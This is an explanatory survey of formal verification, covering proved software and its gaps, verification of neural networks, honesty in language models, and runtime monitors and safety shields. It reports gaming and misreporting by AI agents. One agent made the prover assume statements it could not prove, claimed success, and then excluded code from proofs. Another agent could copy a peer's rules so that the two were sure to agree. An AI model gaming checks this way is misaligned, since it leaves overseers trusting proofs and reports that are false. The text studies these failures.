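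*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. In April 2026, a Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. But a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The agent also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

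Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* draws on a decade of work on cryptographic libraries, including HACL* and libcrux. It reports that bugs repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components remained free of them. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, but the other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves.

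### Effects that the model leaves out

One of Verdi's crashes came from code that Coq had generated from a proved program. A function collected missing log entries by calling itself once for each entry. The proof did not cover how much memory the calls would use. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory for these calls and crashed.

Most proofs also ignore a program's running time, which can reveal secrets. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the right answer, and this can be proved. But the check takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so an attacker who can time it precisely can find that letter in at most 26 tries, then move on to the second. Finding the whole password this way takes at most 208 tries, compared with up to 26⁸ (about 209 billion)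 without timing.

Cryptographers avoid such leaks with constant-time programming. They never let a secret determine which branch a program takes or which memory address it uses, and they never pass a secret to an instruction whose duration varies. HACL* comes with proofs that it follows these rules. But *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that HACL* assumes multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some processors.

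Some recent Apple, Intel and Arm processors can leak secrets even from code that follows the rules. To save time, they search data in memory for values that resemble addresses and fetch the contents of those addresses in advance. *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) describes GoFetch, an attack that exploits this on Apple processors. The attacker arranges for a value in the victim's memory to resemble an address only if the secret has a certain form, then times later memory accesses to learn whether the processor fetched from that address. Researchers used GoFetch to extract secret keys from constant-time programs, which never use the key as an address.

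Engineers can respond by including more of the hardware in the proof. Sprengers and colleagues designed a defence in which the processor ignores data marked as secret when it searches for addresses, and proved that the search then leaks nothing extra. The defence slowed their test programs by an average of 0.36 per cent. Lau and colleagues proved that, on a small processor, programs following the constant-time rules leak no secrets through cycle-by-cycle timing. Their proof does not cover power consumption or attackers with physical access to the machine.

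A proof about a program always depends on some assumptions about the physical world. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of its operating system kernel. For example, the proofs assume that hardware devices that write directly to memory will not overwrite the kernel, and their predictions would no longer hold if a cosmic ray changed the contents of memory.

### Testing a specification

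We can test a specification by giving it right outputs, which it should accept, and wrong ones, which it should reject. For the largest number in [5, 3, 7], the right output is 7, and we might try 0, 5 and 8 as wrong ones:

| Condition on the result *m* | 7 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| *m* is at least as large as every number in the list | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
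| *m* is at least as large as every number in the list, and is in the list | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications, using the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects as a reward. Such tests can find faults in the specification even when the program is right. Of 1,316 VCG samples that passed both Dafny and the hidden tests, only 535 also passed checks of their preconditions and postconditions.

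The tests cover only the inputs someone tries. Suppose the condition is that *m* is in the list and at least as large as the first and last numbers. It gives the right verdict on all four outputs for [5, 3, 7], but for [1, 9, 2] it wrongly accepts 2. The tester must also know which outputs are wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) notes that when a task has several right outputs, changing one can produce another. For example, if a function may return any position of the number 4 in [4, 4], a good specification has to accept both positions.

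Preconditions need tests too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a specification for it whose precondition excluded the character "+". The verifier accepted the specification without errors, although the proof guaranteed nothing for that input.

Another method is to break the program deliberately and run the verifier again. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of the code at random. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require whatever the disabled code did. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, but this took an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another. A person must still decide whether the missing requirement matters.

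### Proving properties of a specification

A proof can cover inputs that the tests miss. To check a specification of the largest number in a list, we can try to prove that only one result satisfies it. Suppose *m* and *k* both satisfy the condition in the last row of the table. Then *m* is at least *k* because *k* is in the list, and *k* is at least *m* because *m* is in the list, so they are equal. The proof fails for the condition about the first and last numbers, because both 2 and 9 satisfy it for [1, 9, 2].

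A specification can allow exactly one result for every list and still be wrong, for example by asking for the smallest number when we want the largest. A test with [5, 3, 7] exposes this mistake, because the specification rejects 7. We can also try to prove that at least one input satisfies the precondition, which would have exposed the impossible assumption that 3ˣ = 5 for a natural number x.

For larger systems, researchers check a specification by proving that it has consequences users would recognise. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value, which confirmed that IronFleet's specification allowed a request to be executed repeatedly. seL4's developers proved that their specification of the kernel implies the security properties they intended, though users may still expect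 things it does not cover.

A proved property can be weaker than it sounds. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. Showing that other programs can read the compressed data also requires a proof that it conforms to the standard format, as Claude provided for the Linux kernel's zlib code.

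### Independent review and ordinary tests

Someone still has to compare the specification with what people want, and watch for shortcuts. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements, it added commands that made the prover assume them, and reported success. After Philipp noticed and banned this, agents excluded code from the proof instead. Some code, such as that handling network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so a person has to check what the agents exclude.

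A second model can provide an independent reading of the requirements. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes formal eligibility rules, another writes a program for the same rules, and Dafny checks whether the two agree. But the second agent can call the first agent's rules from its program, which guarantees agreement without independent work. The researchers searched for such cases and removed them from their results. Two models could also misread the original text in the same way, and Dafny would not detect the error.

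Testing a proved program against other people's software can expose mistakes the proof missed. Philipp's SSH program completed its first exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, but could not exchange encrypted data with it, which revealed the misordered values. Two copies of Philipp's program would have worked together, because both would have made the same mistake. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the specifications, the connecting code and the verification tools they had studied. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Such tests run on a real machine instead of a model of one.

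### The case against "formally verified software"

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that a bug report is easier to check than a claim of verification. A bug report describes a failure that others can reproduce. Software checks the steps of a proof, but people still have to check the definitions, the model and the prover. A mistake in any of these can undermine a claim that covers every input.

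Readers used to assume that researchers had chosen meaningful properties to prove, since the work was difficult and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts also reviewed the results and built on them. Keles estimates that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which makes this scrutiny hard to maintain. Keles is optimistic about proofs but wants people to state which properties they proved and what they had to trust, instead of calling whole programs verified.

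Writing a specification can be useful even if nobody relies on the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations. Tolmach and Klaus attribute such results to the decisions people have to make when they formalise a program. For example, to specify a queue that several processes use at once, they have to decide whether memory can run out and which operations another process can interrupt. Each decision may reveal a case that the programmer forgot, and the resulting bug reports are easy to check, as Keles would want.

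These fixes do not show that the rest of the code is correct. The proofs apply to Claude's interpretation of the program in Lean, so they do not cover any error that this version omits. In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems that scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the code. When the benchmark's researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol for coordinating servers, it largely reproduced the description from the original Raft paper. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code by fixed rules where possible. They also suggest running the program and an executable version of the formal description on the same generated inputs, which catches some differences but cannot prove that none remain.

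## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A programmer who writes binary search knows why it works and can state that reason as an invariant. Training instead adjusts a neural network's weights until the network does well on a set of examples, so a proof about the network usually has to start from the weights alone. But feed-forward networks have no loops and use only a few kinds of operation, so software can search for a proof without human help.

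The user specifies a region of possible inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier must prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output, or find one that doesn't. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a particular photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. The acceptable outputs would be those that give "stop sign" the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness. Even this small region contains far too many images to test one by one.

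### An exact answer and its cost

Most verifiers handle networks built with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Each hidden unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. If we fix a pattern of which units receive a positive sum, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs 0, so the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then determine whether any input in the region fits the pattern and gives a forbidden output. A network with *n* hidden units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so a verifier can settle the question by trying them all. Katz, Barrett and colleagues use this argument in *Reluplex* (2017) to show that their method can always reach an answer.

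The argument fails for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because fixing a pattern doesn't make them linear. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with such functions is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Whether that theory is decidable was an open problem when the paper appeared.

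With 300 hidden units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, and we can't expect a shortcut that always works, because Katz and colleagues show that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, because we only have to run the network on it. But a fast method that always found one could also be used to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

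One of these is 3-SAT. It asks whether we can set some variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause looks like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". We can turn this into a question about a network by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause, the network computes

```
1 - ReLU(1 - (a + b + (1 - c)))
```

The result is 0 if all three parts of the clause are false, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all *m* clauses, and the sum equals *m* exactly when every clause is true. A method that could always tell whether some input makes the sum equal *m* could therefore solve 3-SAT.

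The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1 for this to work, since setting every variable to ½ would make every clause count as true. The network can enforce this by also computing ReLU(*x* − ½) + ReLU(½ − *x*) for each variable *x*, which, for *x* between 0 and 1, equals ½ only if *x* is 0 or 1. The expression Katz and colleagues print for this step does not exclude ½. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is just as hard with only one layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a bound that was missing from an earlier proof of NP-completeness.

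The problem is still NP-complete, but in October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been a common reason to expect exponential running times in the worst case. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out that an older, weaker hypothesis remains plausible, under which no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in 2 to the power of *n*⁰·⁹⁹ steps. The discovery doesn't help verifiers in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

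### Bounds from intervals and linear expressions

A verifier can avoid much of this cost by computing a range that contains every possible output but may be too wide. Suppose a network has one input *x*, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that do the same thing:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x)
y  = h1 - h2
```

The output *y* is always 0. Interval propagation computes a range for each value in turn, as Linux's eBPF checker does for programs. Both *h1* and *h2* lie between 0 and 1, so the computed range for their difference, *y*, is −1 to 1. This range is correct but not very useful, because the method doesn't record that *h1* and *h2* are equal, just as a range checker doesn't record that both factors in *r* × *r* are the same.

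Splitting the input region tightens the bound. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, both units are also between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is between −0.5 and 0.5. The half from 0.5 to 1 gives the same result. With *k* equal pieces the bound is ±1/*k*, so it takes ten pieces to prove that *y* stays within 0.1 of zero, and no number of pieces is enough to prove that *y* is exactly zero. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into ten gives 100,000 pieces, and an image has thousands of inputs.

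A better method is to track each value as a linear expression in *x*. Since *x* is never negative here, ReLU(*x*) = *x*. So *h1* = *x*, *h2* = *x* and *y* = *x* − *x* = 0, which is exact without any splitting.

### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Now let *x* range from −1 to 1. ReLU(*x*) is no longer linear, because it is 0 on one half of the range and *x* on the other. Verifiers enclose it between two straight lines, which they call a linear relaxation. If a unit's input lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

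```
a * x  <=  ReLU(x)  <=  u * (x - l) / (u - l)
```

for any number *a* from 0 to 1. In our example, the upper line is (*x* + 1)/2. Using the upper line for *h1* and the lower line for *h2* gives *y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − *ax*. With *a* = 0, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, which is no better than intervals. With *a* = ½, the *x* terms cancel and *y* is at most ½. By symmetry it is at least −½.

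To finish the proof, the verifier splits the problem into two cases according to whether the input to *h1* is positive. If *x* is at least 0, both units output *x*, so *y* is 0. If *x* is at most 0, both units output 0, so *y* is again 0. The two cases cover every input, so *y* is always 0.

Larger networks need many such splits. The verifier bounds the output in each case, discards the case if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits it on another unit. It stops if it finds a counterexample. This method is called branch and bound. With exact arithmetic, it always gives the right answer eventually for ReLU networks, because splitting on every unit leaves only linear formulas.

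The best-known verifier of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. It chooses the slope *a* for each unit (the "alpha") by optimisation. It uses a second set of adjustable numbers (the "beta") to take account of each case's assumptions when it computes the bounds. Most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

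### Aircraft collision avoidance

The first standard test for these methods was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

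Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For a property about distant, slower aircraft, proofs for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing in total, and the verifier timed out on four more. Fixing about 10 per cent of the units often settled all the others, so the verifier had to try far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

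The verifier also found a region where one network gave advice that contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property was false for 35 networks, but people later judged their behaviour acceptable. The specification had not allowed for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

Verifiers are now much faster. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 combinations of network and property in the standard test, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. These proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that aircraft following the advice will not collide.

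### What current verifiers can prove

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part in 2025. In July 2026 there were eleven, with 13 tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them (94 per cent). It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182 with counterexamples. Some of its results were:

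| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight remains stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording doesn't change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid models | 4,000–680,000 | Physical limits roughly respected | 62 | 6 | 1 |
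| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier solved every problem for the largest network, VGG-16, but did poorly on the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. A network's size matters less than the size of the input region and how hard it is to bound the network's operations with straight lines. The input regions for VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, multiply computed values together and use smooth functions, which makes the bounds looser. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly.

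The rates also depend on which problems people submit. The team that proposed the transformer problems first removed those that a simple method could prove and those for which a standard attack found a counterexample. A rate of 123 out of 200 therefore doesn't mean that these networks are robust on 61.5 per cent of images.

Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claimed proof, and accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its proposers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or came without a valid counterexample.

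One benchmark tests directly for false proofs by using networks with counterexamples that are hard to find. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 problems, but the organisers penalised its answer to the last one. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then not have to trust the verifiers, which are large and change quickly, just as proof-carrying code removes the need to trust program provers. This would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write in two months. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems without a penalty.

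A checked proof could still rely on slightly different arithmetic from the computer's. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. If an output is very close to the limit, rounding can push it over. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, widen their bounds to allow for rounding errors.

### Training against the bounds

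Developers can use certified training to make a network more robust and its robustness easier to prove. This method computes bounds on the network's scores for a whole region around each training example, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case those bounds allow. Suppose an image shows a cat, and for all small changes to it the "cat" score lies between 2 and 5 and the "dog" score between 1 and 3. The bounds allow "dog" to score 3 while "cat" scores 2, so training would continue until the lowest "cat" score is above the highest "dog" score.

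Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained this way, which alpha-beta-CROWN then tried to verify on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images, and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
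| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories, which ordinary networks classify correctly well over 90 per cent of the time. Even a guarantee against changes of 2/255, which are hard to see, lowers accuracy considerably, and a guarantee against changes of 8/255 lowers it much more.

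On the first task, the wide network is more accurate than the standard network but has been proved robust in fewer cases. It might still be more robust. If every undecided case turned out to be robust, its rate would be 74.61 per cent, against 72.62 per cent for the standard network. But the standard network is better for someone who needs a guarantee, because it has more proofs.

### Properties built into the network

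Some properties can hold whatever weights training produces. One is monotonicity, which means raising an input never lowers the output. For example, when a database estimates how many rows match a query, widening the query should not reduce the estimate. Developers can train an ordinary network and check for monotonicity afterwards, but the network may not have it. In a VNN-COMP benchmark of monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, all 50 properties were false.

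A ReLU network is monotone by construction if none of its weights is negative. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so raising an input can't lower any unit in the first layer. The same is true of each later layer and of the output. The training program can enforce this by setting every negative weight to 0 after each step.

This restriction also excludes some useful functions. If no weight is negative, a ReLU network's output can only rise at a constant or growing rate as an input rises, so the network cannot represent a quantity that levels off. Designers can fix this by adding units that output the smallest of their inputs. These units are also monotone, so the proof still holds.

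Designers can also limit a network's sensitivity, meaning how much its outputs can change for a given change in the input. If each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, the whole network multiplies it by at most the product of these factors, *L*. If the highest score leads the next by *m*, no change to the input smaller than *m*/(2*L*) can alter the network's choice, because each score changes by less than *m*/2. With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the choice is safe against any change smaller than 0.2. We can establish this by running the network once, without a search.

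In an ordinary network the product is usually too large to be useful. For example, thirty layers with a factor of 1.5 each give about 190,000. The product can also be far above the true sensitivity. In the network that computes *h1* − *h2*, the output never changes, but the factors multiply to 2 because the calculation treats the layers separately. Designers therefore restrict the weights so that every layer has a factor of at most 1. This keeps *L* from exceeding 1 however deep the network is, but the restriction makes it harder for the network to separate similar inputs from different classes.

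### Proofs based on how a network works

The methods so far treat a network as a collection of numbers. If researchers understood how the network reaches its answers, they might be able to write a shorter proof, as programmers do with invariants. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a network produces its outputs.)

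*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation of a model into a verifier program, which takes the model's weights and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. This proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy, not a statement about every input. A wrong explanation cannot make the guarantee false, but it makes the guaranteed accuracy low or the computation long.

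Understanding how a model works can shorten a proof of its accuracy. For example, suppose the model's input is a list of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ such lists, or about 16.8 million, and the longest proof runs the model on all of them. If we know that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output, we can instead measure how much more attention it gives one number than another for each of the 4,096 pairs, and assume the worst about how these differences combine in a list. This takes far less computation, but the guaranteed accuracy is lower because real lists are rarely as bad as the worst case.

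Gross and colleagues found that proofs using more understanding of the model could be shorter, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They identify small, unstructured errors as the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation accounts for most of a calculation but leaves 100 unexplained errors of up to 0.01 each. If these behave like random noise, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1, and later layers can enlarge this. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead, but these would not be guarantees.

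Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work. The 2024 models had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model, so they were much simpler than the systems people use.

### Replacing the network with a program

Another option is to use a network only to discover a good method, then write that method as an ordinary program and discard the network. In the example above, the extracted program would be `return 0`. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe AI includes a step like this, in which AI systems extract what a network has learned. The developer can then prove the program correct with the methods used for other software. Nobody has to prove that the program matches the network, because the network no longer runs. If the extraction loses something, the program may perform worse, but the proof is still valid.

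If the network stays in use, the developer does need a proof that the two agree. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, one for each region, and asked whether the network's output always stays within a set margin of the formula. Camera images are hard to describe mathematically, so they placed a second network in front of the controller to generate images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other. The guarantee covers only images that the second network can generate, and real cameras may produce others.

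Extraction is most promising where a short program can do the network's task. ACAS Xu's developers went in the opposite direction, replacing a readable table with opaque networks because the table was too big. A language model that answers questions about law, chemistry and cooking may have no description much shorter than its weights. A readable program with billions of special cases would not be much easier to verify than the network.

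### Language models and honesty

Two sentence classifiers are the closest VNN-COMP comes to language. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, which European law requires chatbots to disclose. The other deals with medical questions. To build the test, the researchers used software, including a language model, to reword each sentence in many ways. A separate network turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers took the smallest box in 30 dimensions that contains all versions of a sentence. The verifiers must then prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the correct class.

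Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces. A proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, which may include ones nobody thought of. It also covers only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

None of the competition's main problems involved a model that writes text, though Ladner and colleagues cite early work on computing bounds for larger GPT-style models. The size of these models makes them hard to verify, and the properties people want to prove may also be false. People keep finding prompts that get past a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests. If such a prompt exists, even a perfect verifier could only report it as a counterexample.

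Nobody has stated properties such as honesty precisely enough for a verifier to check them. Some narrow kinds of truthfulness are easy to specify. For example, we could require a model to output the right sum for every pair of whole numbers below 1,000, and check this by running all million cases. But most questions people ask have no formula for the right answer, and checking a model against a list of known facts covers only those facts.

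Honesty is also different from being right. Someone who says a shop is closed is honest if they believe it, even if the shop is open. Two language models could give identical answers to every prompt while only one has internal states that match its answers. A specification that mentions only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Verifiers can also check conditions on hidden units, but someone would have to define which patterns in those units count as believing that a shop is closed, and do the same for every other claim a model might make.

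Developers could instead train a second network to judge honesty and try to prove that the model's answers always satisfy it. In a VNN-COMP benchmark with a similar design, one network generates road images with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance because no simple formula can compute it from the pixels. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Each proof shows that the estimate is close to the requested distance, but if the estimate is wrong, the vehicle in the image could be at a different distance. A proof that a model always satisfies an honesty judge would have the same weakness, and a model trained to satisfy the judge might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

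## Checking each action before it takes effect

A designer can also leave a network unproved and put a small proved program between it and whatever it acts on. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow method, bubble sort, is correct, and have a fast method that is too complicated to prove. They give the fast program a proved tool that can move items around but can't add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the tool checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

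The combined system always produces a correctly sorted list. Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the fast sorting. If the system checked only the order, the fast program could return [1, 2, 3] for every list, and without the deadline, the program could run forever. Melo and colleagues also replace a rejected output with a safe default, but here the default is a full answer, so users lose only speed.

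Checking whether a steering command is the right one is much harder than checking whether a list is sorted. For machines and AI agents, the check therefore usually establishes only that a trusted program could still prevent harm after the action.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

The simplest check is a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before it breaks a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules such a monitor can enforce. For example, a rule might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file, since it might leak the contents. The monitor needs one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program reads a file. If the program tries to send a message while the bit is 1, the monitor stops it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the monitor never has to predict what the program will do.

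The monitor can enforce this rule because every violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the program does later can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch and stop a program can enforce only safety properties.

Suppose the rule is that a seller's program must provide a service after a customer pays for it. A monitor can prevent the program from doing anything else first, but the program may do nothing at all, and stopping it won't deliver the service. The monitor also can never conclude that the program has broken the rule, because the program might still provide the service at the next step.

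Designers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that a monitor can enforce. For example, a bank's monitor can ensure that the seller never receives the money before delivering the service. The customer may still not get the service, but they keep the money.

A deadline makes a violation happen at a definite moment, but a monitor can't always enforce one. Schneider considers the rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory to distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from events, such as the passing of time, that it can only observe.

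Schneider's monitors also require that the program cannot alter them and that they observe every relevant action. A large system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the guarantee fails if the monitor does not cover one of them.

### A trusted controller in reserve

An aircraft has to keep flying, so stopping its control program would not make it safe. Control engineers therefore keep a second controller ready, an arrangement called Simplex that Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". An advanced controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller before the machine leaves the region in which the trusted controller can keep it safe.

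For example, suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 6 metres per second, and the trusted controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs 6² / (2 × 2) = 9 metres to stop. But if the decision module checks only twice a second, the advanced controller might accelerate between checks. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would cover 3.25 metres in half a second and reach 7 metres per second. It would then need another 12.25 metres to stop, so the module must switch to the trusted controller if the wall is less than 15.5 metres away. With ten checks a second, the module could wait until the distance was 10.22 metres.

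The switching point also depends on what engineers can prove about the trusted controller. If they can prove only that it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the module has to switch at 27.75 metres when it checks twice a second, even if the real brakes are much better. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this unnecessary caution for mobile robots. Their system has several trusted controllers and calculates, as the robot moves, the region in which those controllers can keep it safe under current conditions. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and when the advanced controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

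Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should always stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Engineers trust the secondary controller because it is simple and has a long record. This is good evidence, but weaker than a proof.

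*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not have to do the advanced controller's job. A self-driving car's trusted controller might only be able to pull over and stop, which makes it much easier to prove correct than a controller that can drive across a city. Engineers also have to prove that faults in the advanced controller can't corrupt the trusted one, and that the trusted one always runs in time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to systems that use deep learning, notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

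### Computing a shield

A computer can work out the safe region and the permitted actions from a model of the surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the resulting component a shield. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible and may try dangerous actions while learning.

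Shielding methods treat safety as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the system chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any result that the model allows. The system loses if it reaches an unsafe state. To find the states from which the system can always avoid losing, a program starts with a list of all safe states. It crosses out every state in which each available action could lead to a state that is not on the list, and repeats this until there are no more states to cross out. The shield then allows an action only if every possible result is on the remaining list.

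Suppose a water tank must always hold between 1 and 10 litres, and we measure it in whole litres. In one step, an open inlet valve changes the level by 0 to +2, and a closed valve changes it by −1 to 0:

| Level now | Next level if open | Next level if closed | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | open |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 | open or closed |
| 3 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 2 to 7 | open or closed |
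| 8 | 8 to 10 | 7 to 8 | open or closed |
| 9 | 9 to 11 | 8 to 9 | closed |
| 10 | 10 to 12 | 9 to 10 | closed |

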